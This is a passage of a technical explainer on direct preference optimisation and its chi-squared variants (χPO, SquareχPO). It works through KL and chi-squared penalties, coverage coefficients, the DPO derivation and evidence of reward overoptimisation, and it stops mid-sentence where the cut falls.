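# Offline preference optimisation with KL and chi-squared regularisation: DPO, χPO and the choice of loss

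## Preference data, reference policies and divergences

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a way of training a language model on human judgements about which of two responses is better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed it as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Under RLHF, a developer first fits a reward model, a network that gives every response a score, and then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses that score well. DPO fits the language model directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

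Both procedures penalise the trained model for moving away from the model it started as. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual penalty is too weak and changes one line of DPO to strengthen it. The resulting method is χPO, short for χ²-preference optimisation. *Square χPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) then replaces χPO's loss function to produce SquareχPO. The formulas for these methods differ only slightly, but following the differences takes some vocabulary from statistics and reinforcement learning.

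### Comparisons and the Bradley-Terry model

A policy assigns a probability, π(y | x), to every possible response y to a prompt x. A language model is a policy. Training starts from a reference policy, π_ref, which is usually a model already fine-tuned on examples of good answers. To build a preference dataset, developers sample two responses to each prompt independently from π_ref and ask an annotator which is better. Each row of the dataset holds a prompt, two responses and a label, 0 or 1, that records the annotator's choice. The setting is offline, which means that nobody generates or labels new responses during training.

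In real datasets, the responses often were not sampled from π_ref. Developers like to reuse public comparisons, and the model that wrote those responses may not be available. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues fine-tune a model on the preferred responses and use it as π_ref, which reduces the mismatch but does not remove it. The theory behind χPO and SquareχPO assumes there is no mismatch.

The Bradley-Terry model connects the labels to quality. It supposes that each response has a true reward r*(x, y), a number that nobody observes, and that the chance of an annotator preferring y to y′ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

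P(y preferred to y′ | x) = σ(r*(x, y) − r*(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Two equally good responses each win half the time. A reward gap of 1 gives the better response a preference probability of 1/(1 + e^(−1)), about 0.73, and a gap of 3 gives it about 0.95. At a gap of 1, roughly 27 labels in 100 therefore favour the worse response, even if every annotator reports honestly. DPO's derivation depends on the fact that these probabilities are determined only by reward differences, so adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt does not change the distribution of labels.

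Human preferences do not quite fit the Bradley-Terry model. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) lists two common violations: cyclic preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A) and annotators with different tastes. Most of the guarantees for DPO and χPO still assume that the model holds.

### True reward, learned reward and overoptimisation

The goal is a policy π with high average true reward J(π), where the average is over prompts and over π's responses to them. Theorists usually state results in terms of the gap J(π*) − J(π̂), where π̂ is the policy that training produces and π* is a comparator, which can be any policy one would like to match, not necessarily the best one.

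Nobody can compute J from the data, because r* is hidden. What the comparisons do allow is an estimate of the reward, r̂, and the estimate is good for the kinds of response that the dataset contains and unreliable elsewhere. Maximising r̂ without restraint moves probability towards whatever responses r̂ happens to overrate. Hence the standard objective subtracts a penalty:

maximise (average of r̂ under π) − β · D(π ‖ π_ref).

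Here D is some measure of how far π has moved from π_ref, and β sets the strength of the penalty. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty is needed mainly because the reward model is accurate only near the distribution that supplied its training data. They add that it also keeps the responses varied. DPO's loss is derived from this maximisation, although DPO never carries it out explicitly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) call holding a policy within some divergence of a reference a "consensus recipe".

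The penalty is meant to prevent overoptimisation, in which true quality falls while the learned reward, or the training objective, keeps improving. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human labels were too expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 comparisons instead. They trained smaller reward models on those labels and then optimised against the smaller models. As optimisation continued, the score from the large model first rose and then fell. DPO and its relatives have no separate reward model to exploit, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) shows that a curve of the same form describes them well, using win rates judged by GPT-4 as a proxy for true quality.

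Huang and colleagues distinguish overoptimisation from ordinary overfitting. Overoptimisation comes from alternatives that the dataset does not cover, so the learner has no direct evidence of their value. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example. One action always gives a reward of ½. Every other action gives a reward of 1 with probability ¼ and 0 otherwise, so its average reward is only ¼. The dataset consists almost entirely of the first action. But if one of the others appears once and happens to give a reward of 1, its observed average is 1, and a learner that picks the highest average will choose it. With ten such actions, each seen once, the chance that at least one has an observed average of 1 is about 94%.

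The standard remedy in offline reinforcement learning is pessimism, which means lowering each candidate's estimated reward in proportion to its uncertainty and then choosing the candidate with the highest adjusted estimate. With the penalty that Rashidinejad and colleagues use, an action seen once loses ten times as much estimated reward as one seen a hundred times, so a single lucky reward is no longer enough for an action to be chosen.

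For a language model, the candidates are whole policies, and nobody can count how often each possible response occurs because most never do. A divergence from π_ref can replace the count if it grows with the uncertainty, but not every divergence does.

### KL and chi-squared

Fix a prompt and let ρ(y) = π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x). This is the density ratio: 1 where training has left a response's probability alone, 3 where training has tripled it. An f-divergence is the average, over responses drawn from π_ref, of some function of that ratio:

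D_f(π ‖ π_ref) = E_{y∼π_ref}[f(ρ(y))], with f convex and f(1) = 0.

The divergence is never negative, and it is zero when the two policies agree. When there are many prompts, we also average it over them. The choice of f determines how heavily the divergence penalises large ratios relative to small ones.

Taking f(ρ) = ρ log ρ gives the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which simplifies to the average of log ρ under π. Since KL is not symmetric, the literature calls this direction "reverse KL", and *Beyond Reverse KL* (2023), which extends DPO to other f-divergences, describes it as the default choice. Taking f(ρ) = ½(ρ − 1)² gives the chi-squared divergence:

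D_χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = ½ · E_{y∼π_ref}[(ρ(y) − 1)²].

The ½ is the convention of Huang and colleagues. Many textbooks leave it out, and their values are then twice as large.

Suppose that a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B, and that π_ref gives A probability 0.9 and B probability 0.1. Training produces a policy that chooses each half the time. The density ratios are 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 for A and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for B. With natural logarithms,

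- D_KL = 0.5 · log 0.56 + 0.5 · log 5 ≈ 0.51
- D_χ² = ½ · [0.9 · (0.56 − 1)² + 0.1 · (5 − 1)²] ≈ 0.89

Nearly all of the chi-squared value comes from B, the response that training has made five times as likely. If training goes further and the policy always answers B, KL rises to log 10 ≈ 2.30 and chi-squared to 4.5. The gap is much larger when B is rare under the reference policy. If π_ref gives B a probability of 0.001 and the trained policy always answers B, KL is about 6.9 and chi-squared is 499.5. Making B a hundred times rarer therefore triples KL but multiplies chi-squared by 111. KL cannot exceed chi-squared by such a large factor, because it is never more than twice the chi-squared divergence in this convention.

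### Coverage and concentrability

The coverage coefficient of a policy is its average density ratio, taken over the policy's own responses:

C^π = E_{y∼π}[ρ(y)].

It is large when π favours responses that the data rarely contain. It equals 1 for π_ref itself and 0.5 · 0.56 + 0.5 · 5 ≈ 2.78 for the half-and-half policy above.

This is the chi-squared divergence in another form. Averaging ρ over π's responses is the same as averaging ρ² over π_ref's, because multiplying by ρ converts one average into the other. Expanding the square in the definition then gives

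2 · D_χ² = E_{π_ref}[ρ²] − 2 · E_{π_ref}[ρ] + 1 = C^π − 2 + 1,

since the average of ρ under π_ref is always 1. So C^π = 1 + 2 · D_χ², and the example agrees: 1 + 2 · 0.89 ≈ 2.78. A reader who checks the original paper should know that Huang and colleagues at one point write D_χ² for the average ratio itself. The shift and the scaling make no difference to what they are doing there, but they do to anyone plugging in numbers.

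The coefficient C^π limits how much the error of an estimate r̂ can grow when responses come from π instead of π_ref. If r̂ has root-mean-square error ε over responses from π_ref, its average absolute error over responses from π is at most √(C^π) · ε, by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. The error can therefore grow by a factor of up to about 1.7 when the coefficient is 2.78, and up to about 32 when it is 1,000.

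For a policy that always gives one response, the coverage coefficient C^π is 1/π_ref(response). If π_ref gives that response probability ½, the coefficient is 2. If the probability is 1/(2n) and the dataset has n pairs, the coefficient is 2n, and the response appears once on average among the 2n sampled; for large n, about 37% of such datasets will not contain it. With real text, the coefficient quickly becomes very large. If a policy always wrote the same 100-token reply, and π_ref gave each token (word fragment) probability ½, the coefficient would be 2^100, or about 10^30. Policies with low coverage coefficients are therefore those that still spread their probability over many wordings.

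Rashidinejad and colleagues' definition uses the largest density ratio, while Huang and colleagues' uses the average. With the largest ratio, the half-and-half policy would score 5 instead of 2.78. The average never exceeds the maximum, and the two are equal for a policy that always gives the same response to a single prompt.

Concentrability describes how a guarantee depends on such a coefficient. Under *single-policy concentrability*, the amount of data needed to match a comparator π* depends only on the coverage of π*. Under *all-policy concentrability*, it depends on the worst-covered policy in the class that training searches over (for a language model, every setting of the network's weights). Suppose π* has a coefficient of 2 and an undesirable policy in the class has a coefficient of 1,000. If the data requirement grows in proportion to the coefficient, the all-policy guarantee requires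 500 times as many comparisons as the single-policy one.

Algorithms that maximise r̂ greedily typically have all-policy guarantees, while pessimistic algorithms can have stronger, single-policy guarantees. Under a single-policy guarantee, the trained policy also should not end up much worse than π_ref, the model it started from, because π_ref has a coefficient of 1.

### The link function and the outer loss

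DPO and its variants compute a loss on each row of the dataset. Each method assigns a response an implicit reward, β · φ(ρ(y)), where the link function φ is, up to a constant, the derivative of the function f that defines the divergence in the penalty. The margin m is the preferred response's implicit reward minus the rejected one's, and σ(m) is the probability that the model gives to the observed label. An outer loss then scores that prediction.

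One can change DPO's link and its loss independently. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) presents identity preference optimisation (IPO), which keeps DPO's link and changes the loss. χPO keeps DPO's loss and takes its link from the sum of the chi-squared and KL divergences. SquareχPO combines that link with the Brier loss, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the 0/1 label.

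| Method | Link function φ(ρ) | Outer loss |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | log ρ | log-loss: −log σ(m) |
| IPO | log ρ | squared error on the margin: (m − ½)² |
| χPO | ρ + log ρ | log-loss: −log σ(m) |
| SquareχPO | ρ + log ρ | Brier loss: (1 − σ(m))² |

The table leaves out a constant factor in IPO's loss and a clipping step that χPO and SquareχPO apply to the margin.

DPO contains two logarithms that are easy to confuse. The one in the link comes from the KL penalty and acts on a density ratio. The one in the loss comes from maximum likelihood, the usual way of fitting probabilities to yes-or-no labels, and does not depend on the penalty. Suppose β = 1 and training has doubled the probability of the preferred response and halved that of the rejected one. The link's logarithm turns the ratios 2 and ½ into implicit rewards of 0.69 and −0.69, which give a margin of 1.39 and a predicted probability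 of 0.8. The loss is then −log 0.8, or 0.22. Under χPO, the same ratios give a margin of 2.89 and a probability of about 0.95, and the same log-loss gives 0.05.

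## How DPO turns a KL penalty into a loss on response pairs

The second stage of RLHF uses reinforcement learning to maximise r̂ minus a KL penalty. This takes a lot of compute because the policy has to generate fresh responses throughout training. Rafailov and colleagues avoid this by solving the maximisation problem analytically. The solution gives the best policy as a function of the reward, and rearranging it gives the reward as a function of the policy. The maximum-likelihood fit that normally produces r̂ in the first stage can therefore train the policy directly.

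### The derivation

Take one prompt x and any reward function r. The second stage looks for the policy π that maximises

E_{y∼π}[r(x, y)] − β · D_KL(π ‖ π_ref).

If π may be any distribution over responses, the maximiser is

π_r(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β).

The formula multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β), and dividing by Z(x) makes the results add up to 1. To check that π_r is optimal, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

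r(x, y) = β log(π_r(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

Substituting this expression for r into the objective cancels the reference probabilities and leaves β log Z(x) − β · D_KL(π ‖ π_r). The first term does not depend on π. The second is zero when π = π_r and negative otherwise, so π_r is the only policy that maximises the objective.

Suppose again that π_ref gives response A probability 0.9 and response B probability 0.1, and that their rewards are 0 and 1. With β = 0.5, exp(r/β) is 1 for A and 7.39 for B, so Z = 0.9 + 0.739 = 1.639. The optimal policy then gives A a probability of about 0.55 and B about 0.45. B's probability would be 0.23 with β = 1 and more than 0.999 with β = 0.1.

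The expression for r contains β log Z(x), and Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, which is hopeless to compute for text. But Z(x) is the same for all responses to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only reward differences. When we subtract the reward of y′ from the reward of y, the two copies of β log Z(x) cancel:

P(y preferred to y′ | x) = σ(β log(π_r(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) − β log(π_r(y′ | x)/π_ref(y′ | x))).

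This holds in particular for the true reward r* and its optimal policy. Nobody knows either, but the labels are samples from these probabilities. So we can put a trainable policy π in place of π_r and choose the one that makes the observed labels most likely. With y⁺ for the preferred response and y⁻ for the rejected one, the result is the DPO loss:

L(π) = −E[log σ(m)], where m = β log ρ(y⁺) − β log ρ(y⁻).

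The expectation is over rows of the dataset. A language model's log-probability for a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so each row needs four such sums, two under π and two under π_ref. Training starts with π = π_ref, so every log-ratio is initially 0, the model gives every label probability ½, and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that any reward function can be written as β log ρ after subtracting a constant for each prompt, provided π_ref gives every response a positive probability. The only constant that works is β log Z. In the example with β = 0.5, this constant is 0.25, so the rewards 0 and 1 become −0.25 and 0.75, and the gap between them is still 1.

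### The gradient

Write p = σ(m) for the probability that the model gives to the observed label. The derivative of −log σ(m) with respect to m is −(1 − p), and π_ref is fixed, so the gradient with respect to the network's weights is

∇L = −β · E[(1 − p) · (∇ log π(y⁺ | x) − ∇ log π(y⁻ | x))].

Gradient descent pushes log π(y⁺) up and log π(y⁻) down with equal weight. The factor 1 − p scales both pushes. It is above ½ when the implicit rewards rank the pair wrongly and close to 0 when they rank it correctly by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues report that removing this factor can cause the language model to degenerate.

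If a pair's log-ratios are +2 for the preferred response and −3 for the rejected one, training has made the preferred response about 7.4 times as likely as it was under π_ref and the rejected one about a twentieth as likely. With β = 0.1, the implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.3, the margin is 0.5, p is about 0.62 and the loss is 0.47. The pair's gradient weight, 1 − p, is 0.38, about three-quarters of its starting value of 0.5. If the log-ratios were swapped, the weight would be 0.62.

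Large changes in the probability of a whole response can come from small changes to each token. The changes above produce a prediction of only 62%. To reach p = 0.95 at β = 0.1, the margin must be 2.94, so the two log-ratios must differ by about 29, which changes the odds between the responses by a factor of roughly six trillion. If both responses have 100 tokens and each contributes half of the gap, the average token's probability changes by only about 16%.

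The preferred response y⁺ can become less likely during DPO training, even though the loss pushes its probability up. The same weights determine the probability of every response, so a step that lowers the probability of the rejected response y⁻ may also lower that of y⁺. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) describes training in which both probabilities fall.

### What β controls

In the RLHF objective, β weights the KL penalty. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes β in the DPO loss as mapping log-ratios to units of implicit reward. The labels determine the size of those units, since a reward gap of 1 means that the better response wins 73% of the time. If DPO fits such a pair exactly, the log-ratios differ by 1/β. The odds between the two responses then change from their value under π_ref by a factor of 2.7 at β = 1, 7.4 at β = 0.5 and about 22,000 at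 β = 0.1. A larger β therefore keeps the policy closer to π_ref, because smaller changes in the log-ratios are enough to fit the labels. Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarising Reddit posts.

β also multiplies the gradient. At the start of training, when p = ½ on every pair, the push is β/2, so a small β means a more distant target and a slower start towards it. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) points out that, under plain stochastic gradient descent, reducing β therefore also acts like reducing the learning rate, which complicates tuning. The effect should be weaker with optimisers such as RMSprop, which Rafailov and colleagues used, because they divide each gradient by its recent typical size and a constant factor mostly drops out.

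The same paper notes that two training runs can have the same loss while their KL divergences from π_ref differ several-fold. This is because the loss depends on β and the log-ratio gap only through their product, so a gap of 5 at β = 0.1 and a gap of 0.5 at β = 1 both give a loss of 0.47. Comparing runs with different values of β therefore requires measuring the KL divergence separately.

### What the loss leaves free

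The DPO loss contains no KL term. It depends on the policy only through differences of log-ratios on the pairs in the dataset. Add any constant c to both log-ratios of a pair and the margin stays the same:

β(log ρ(y⁺) + c) − β(log ρ(y⁻) + c) = β log ρ(y⁺) − β log ρ(y⁻).

Probabilities add up to 1, so when both responses become less likely, others become more likely. Suppose π_ref gives each response in the pair above probability 0.1 and all other responses a combined probability of 0.8. The table shows three policies with the same margin. Its last column assumes that the other responses stay in the same proportions to each other.

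| Log-ratios of y⁺ and y⁻ | π(y⁺) | π(y⁻) | All other responses | DPO loss on the pair | KL from π_ref |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 and −3 | 0.74 | 0.005 | 0.26 | 0.47 | 1.17 |
| −1 and −6 | 0.04 | 0.0002 | 0.96 | 0.47 | 0.14 |
| −8 and −13 | 0.00003 | 0.0000002 | 0.99997 | 0.47 | 0.22 |

The policy in the last row almost never gives the preferred response. Its KL divergence is modest only because of the assumption about proportions. If the policy instead put nearly all of its probability on a single response that has probability 0.001 under π_ref, the divergence would be about 6.9 and the loss on the pair would be the same. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) makes the general point that the DPO and IPO losses control the ratio between the probabilities of the two responses, relative to the same ratio under π_ref, but not how far either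 probability is from its reference value.

In the KL-regularised optimum, the log-ratio for a response is fixed at (r − β log Z)/β, where Z depends on the rewards of all responses, including those outside the pair. If the implicit reward differences are right for every pair of possible responses, then log ρ equals r*/β plus a constant. Probabilities must add up to 1, which determines the constant, so DPO has found exactly the optimal policy. If the differences are right only for the responses in the dataset, the constant can take many values, as in the table.

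The second stage of RLHF usually uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO samples responses from the current policy and subtracts β log ρ from the reward of each one, so it penalises a response that training has made too likely whether or not an annotator ever saw it. Raheja and Pochhi say that DPO, by contrast, enforces the KL constraint only at the optimal solution and not during optimisation, and they give this as the reason DPO overfits more easily than PPO. Even at the end of training, the constraint holds only if the fitted rewards are right for responses outside the dataset.

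### When DPO matches two-stage RLHF

Rafailov and colleagues say that DPO optimises the same objective as RLHF. The trained policy is the KL-regularised optimum for the true reward only if the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, the policy class contains that optimum, and the comparisons cover the responses well enough to determine their rewards.

If the labels do not follow Bradley-Terry, there may be no r* to recover. Suppose annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time, and the dataset has equally many comparisons of each kind. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three the same reward, and DPO leaves π_ref unchanged. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) derives the minimiser of the DPO loss without assuming Bradley-Terry, and shows that it depends on the ratio between the distributions of chosen and rejected responses. The paper warns that DPO may then deviate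 from RLHF. This warning applies to RLHF with the right reward, but an unrestricted Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to the same labels would learn the same reward differences as DPO, so the standard two-stage pipeline would produce the same policy.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue for a further condition in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, which is that the two methods are equivalent if and only if the RLHF optimum gives the preferred response of each pair a higher probability than the rejected one. This condition can fail when π_ref is poor. Suppose π_ref makes the worse response e^15 (about 3.3 million) times as likely as the better one, the reward gap is 1 and β = 0.1. The KL-regularised optimum shifts the log-odds by 10 and still makes the worse response 148 times as likely. But with Bradley-Terry labels and unlimited data, DPO's loss is also smallest when the log-odds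 have shifted by exactly 10, so both methods give the same policy. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF also leaves the worse response more likely. The example is therefore a reason to doubt the target that both methods share, but it does not show that the methods diverge. They do diverge if the labels always agree, because DPO's loss then has no finite minimiser.

The policy-class condition is more troublesome. The closed-form optimum assumes that π can be any distribution over responses, but a neural network with a fixed number of weights cannot represent them all. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that, with unlimited data, DPO finds the implicit reward the network can express that best matches the true preference probabilities, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the dataset. If the network can express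 r* up to a constant for each prompt, the match is exact and DPO returns the RLHF policy. Otherwise, the policy it returns depends on which comparisons the developers collected.

Their counterexample has three responses with rewards 2, 3 and 1, and a policy with a single parameter θ that gives them probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. The reference policy has θ = 0, so all three are equally likely. Raising the first response's probability lowers that of the second, which is the best response. If nearly all the comparisons are between the first response and the third, DPO increases θ, because the first usually wins. With β = 10 and only those comparisons, θ ends at 0.1. The best response's probability drops from 0.333 to 0.301, and the average reward drops from 2 to about 1.97. RLHF with the correct reward would have decreased θ. The drop in reward is small because β is large,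 which is the regime in which the analysis of Gopalan and colleagues is accurate. But it occurs even though the labels are perfectly clean and π_ref favours no response.

According to Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, either two-stage RLHF or DPO can do better when the models are imperfect, depending on whether the reward model or the policy is the one that cannot represent its target. They also construct a case with a sparse true reward in which RLHF needs significantly fewer samples than DPO to recover an effective reward model, even though the two methods have the same optimum.

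The dataset's coverage still matters. It need not compare every pair of responses, because comparing A with B and B with C also determines the difference in reward between A and C. But if no chain of comparisons connects a response to the others, the labels do not determine its reward, and its probability depends on how the network generalises. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) constructs such a case for IPO, in which probability moves to an unseen third response and the KL divergence is unbounded.

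Rafailov and colleagues tested the shared objective on data with unusually good coverage. They fine-tuned GPT-2-large on film reviews, sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 review openings and formed all six pairs from each set of four. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, so they could measure both reward and KL divergence. Across 22 training runs with various methods and settings, DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of KL divergence, beating even a version of PPO that received the classifier's scores directly. No method can achieve a higher reward at a given KL divergence than the exact optimum of the KL-regularised objective, so DPO did better because PPO optimised that objective imperfectly, not because DPO has a better one.

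The continuations in that test were sampled from the reference policy on a narrow task. The condition is much harder to meet in general use. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) informally describes it as requiring infinite data that covers the whole space of prompts and responses.

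## Why the KL penalty does not prevent overoptimisation

No real dataset covers every possible response to a prompt, so it matters how badly DPO can fail when coverage is partial. Besides the IPO case mentioned earlier, *The Importance of Online Data* gives two counterexamples for DPO.

### A counterexample with three responses

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, y₁, y₂ and y₃. The reference policy assigns probability ½ to each of y₁ and y₂ and 0 to y₃, so the dataset contains no information about y₃. The KL-regularised optimum π* also assigns probability 0 to y₃, since any positive probability would make the KL divergence infinite.

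Now take a policy π whose implicit reward, with the optimum's constant β log Z added back, is too low by the same small amount e on both y₁ and y₂. Its probabilities are

π(y₁) = π*(y₁) · exp(−e/β) and π(y₂) = π*(y₂) · exp(−e/β).

These add up to exp(−e/β), and y₃ receives the rest. At β = 0.1, an error of 0.01 gives y₃ a probability of about 10%, and an error of 0.1 gives it 63%. An equal shift in both log-ratios leaves the margin unchanged, so more comparisons of the same kind would not distinguish π from π*.

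Unlike earlier counterexamples, this one does not rely on arbitrarily large reward errors or on annotators who never disagree. The IPO case holds even if training minimises the loss exactly with unlimited data.

The infinite divergence is somewhat artificial, since a language model gives every response a nonzero probability. If π_ref gave y₃ a probability of one in a million and the other two responses had equal rewards, the policy with the error of 0.01 would have a KL divergence of only about 1, but a tenth of its responses would still be y₃, which no annotator had rated.

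*The Importance of Online Data* also gives a construction that doesn't rely on zero probabilities. Suppose π_ref gives some response a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the implicit reward is 10 too high on that response and correct everywhere else. The mean squared error over π_ref's responses is only 100/10,000 = 0.01. But at β = 0.1, the mistake multiplies the response's weight by e^100, so the policy produces almost nothing else.

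DPO's guarantee must therefore cover every policy that training might return. If the mean squared error of the implicit reward is ε, the paper bounds the shortfall from the regularised optimum by a constant times C · √ε, where C is the largest density ratio that any policy in the class can have. For text, C is extremely large. The counterexamples prove that the loss permits bad policies, but they do not prove that gradient descent will find them.

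### What fresh samples add

Online RLHF, by contrast, penalises y₃ as soon as the policy starts to produce it. *The Importance of Online Data* proves that if the reward model's scores lie between −R and R, the RLHF policy's KL divergence from π_ref is at most 2R/β. The guarantee then has the same form as DPO's, but C is the largest density ratio among policies that satisfy this bound. This is never larger than the largest ratio over the whole policy class and can be much smaller.

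RLHF would fail in the same way if its reward model gave y₃ an unlimited score. In practice, developers clip or normalise rewards, whereas DPO's implicit reward, β log ρ, has no comparable limit. For example, a DPO model with 1.4 billion parameters, trained to summarise Reddit posts, ended with a KL divergence of 44.9, and adding a penalty computed on fresh samples reduced it to 27.1.

A KL limit is weak protection against overoptimisation. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is 20. A policy that always gives one response satisfies it even if π_ref gives that response a probability of e^(−20), about two in a billion, which makes the density ratio about 485 million. The paper acknowledges that errors can grow exponentially in this way. It conjectures that KL-regularised RLHF cannot have a useful guarantee that depends only on the coverage of π*, because KL is too weak to produce pessimism. χPO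 is an attempt to fix this weakness.

### The penalty inside the offline loss

DPO's loss does contain a kind of regularisation, which becomes visible when we expand it around a margin of zero, where training starts. Write Δ = log ρ(y⁺) − log ρ(y⁻), so that the margin is βΔ. To second order,

E[−log σ(βΔ)] ≈ log 2 − (β/2) · E[Δ] + (β²/8) · E[Δ²].

The term in E[Δ] favours policies that separate preferred responses from rejected ones. The term in E[Δ²] penalises a difference between the two log-ratios in either direction. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (2024) derives this expansion for a family of convex losses. Only the coefficients change from one loss to another. The expansion is exact for IPO because its loss is quadratic.

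The squared term averages Δ² over the dataset, whereas the KL penalty in the RLHF objective averages log ρ over the trained policy's responses. If both responses in a pair come independently from π_ref, then for each prompt E[Δ²] is twice the variance of log ρ over π_ref's responses. While the trained policy stays close to π_ref, the KL divergence is about half of that variance, so the two penalties are roughly proportional.

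Half the variance of the log-ratio under π_ref can be much smaller than the KL divergence when training makes a rare response common. Suppose again that π_ref gives A probability 0.9 and B probability 0.1, and that the trained policy gives each probability 0.5. Half the variance is 0.22, and the KL divergence is 0.51. If B's reference probability is 0.001 instead, half the variance falls to 0.024 while the KL divergence rises to 2.76, which is more than a hundred times larger than half the variance. B has little effect on a penalty averaged over the data because it rarely appears there.

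Variance also stays the same when every value shifts by the same amount. In the three-response counterexample with equal rewards, an error of 0.01 at β = 0.1 makes log ρ equal to −0.1 on both y₁ and y₂. The variance is zero, so the penalty does not reflect the 10% of probability that has moved to y₃.

With pairs from the current policy, the squared term would do the right job. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, compare the gradients. Holding the sampled pairs fixed, the expected gradient of ½Δ² is

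2 · E[log ρ · ∇log π] − 2 · E[log ρ] · E[∇log π].

If the responses come from π, the average of ∇log π is zero, because probabilities add up to 1. The second product therefore vanishes, leaving twice the gradient of the KL divergence. If the responses come from π_ref, the second product does not vanish. It pushes down the probability of every response in the data, more strongly as the policy moves away from π_ref. But once log ρ is negative on average, the first product pushes the same responses up, and the two pushes cancel on average. The penalty therefore neither causes nor resists a general fall in the probability of the data's responses. Nguyen and colleagues point out the downward push and conclude that the squared term moves probability to responses outside the data, but this conclusion leaves out the first product.

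Nguyen and colleagues also checked the gradients numerically in a problem with four actions. With β near 1, the gradient of the squared term pointed in nearly the same direction as the KL gradient. As β fell towards 0.05, this agreement quickly disappeared, and the two gradients could point in opposing directions. To correct this, they propose reweighting the pairs by their density ratios. *Generalized Preference Optimization* gives a similar example with Gaussian distributions, in which reducing the squared term need not reduce the KL divergence.

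DPO has a further problem because the quadratic approximation to its loss holds only near a margin of zero. The approximation reaches its minimum at a margin of 2, where the predicted probability is 0.88, and then rises, while the actual log-loss keeps falling. At a margin of 3, the approximation gives 0.32 and the actual loss is 0.05. On a pair whose label never varies, DPO therefore keeps widening the margin for as long as training lasts, while IPO stops at its target.

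### Overoptimisation in trained models

The largest set of experiments on whether this happens in practice is in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024). It compares DPO, IPO and SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration), which uses the hinge loss max(0, 1 − m), which is zero once the margin m reaches 1. The experiments used Pythia language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters that were already fine-tuned to summarise Reddit posts. Each method was tested at each model size with seven values of β, and training made one pass through about 92,000 comparisons. GPT-4 then judged the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts against the summaries in the dataset.

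For all three methods, the win rate first rose and then fell as the KL divergence from π_ref grew. With small values of β, most runs reached their highest win rate after only a quarter of the data, then got worse as the KL divergence kept increasing. This is hard to explain as memorisation of repeated examples, since the model had not yet been through the dataset once when the decline began.

The 1B model reached much higher KL divergences than the larger models under the same settings and began to overoptimise almost immediately. IPO generally stayed closer to π_ref than DPO and SLiC at the same β, and at 6.9B it showed little or no overoptimisation. This fits the expansion, since IPO is the only one of the three whose loss grows when the margin is too large. But IPO still peaked and declined at the smaller sizes, so changing the outer loss did not eliminate overoptimisation.

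The study fits the win rates with the curve that Gao and colleagues had used for RLHF,

R(d) = d · (a − b · log d), where d = √D_KL(π ‖ π_ref),

and a and b are constants fitted to the results. This halved the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d did about as well, so the data support a rise and fall more than they support this particular formula. With 256 prompts, a single win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. The case rests on the same pattern recurring across methods and sizes, and DPO and SLiC also produced it with a different model, Gemma 2 2B, on a different dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons.

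A developer could not have detected the decline from the training statistics. For DPO and SLiC, the implicit reward's accuracy in ranking pairs had almost no correlation with the win rate. IPO showed a weak correlation, but only because larger models did better on both measures. The training loss was no more informative. Longer summaries do not fully explain the decline, because a length-corrected version of DPO also overoptimised.

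To see where the probability goes, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* also trains a small recurrent network on an artificial task in which every sequence can be listed. The network was fine-tuned on three sequences, then trained on a single comparison between two of them. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data, mostly to a few such sequences. Results varied between repeated DPO runs, as expected from a loss with many minimisers. One comparison is an extreme case, but real preference datasets are also tiny relative to the space of possible responses.

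### When the preferred response becomes less likely

As the previous section explained, shared weights can make the preferred response less likely even though the loss pushes it up. There is also a simple accounting reason to expect a fall. If both responses in each pair come from π_ref, the average log-ratio over all responses in the data is −D_KL(π_ref ‖ π), which cannot be positive. (This divergence has its arguments in the opposite order from the RLHF penalty.) Splitting the average between preferred and rejected responses gives

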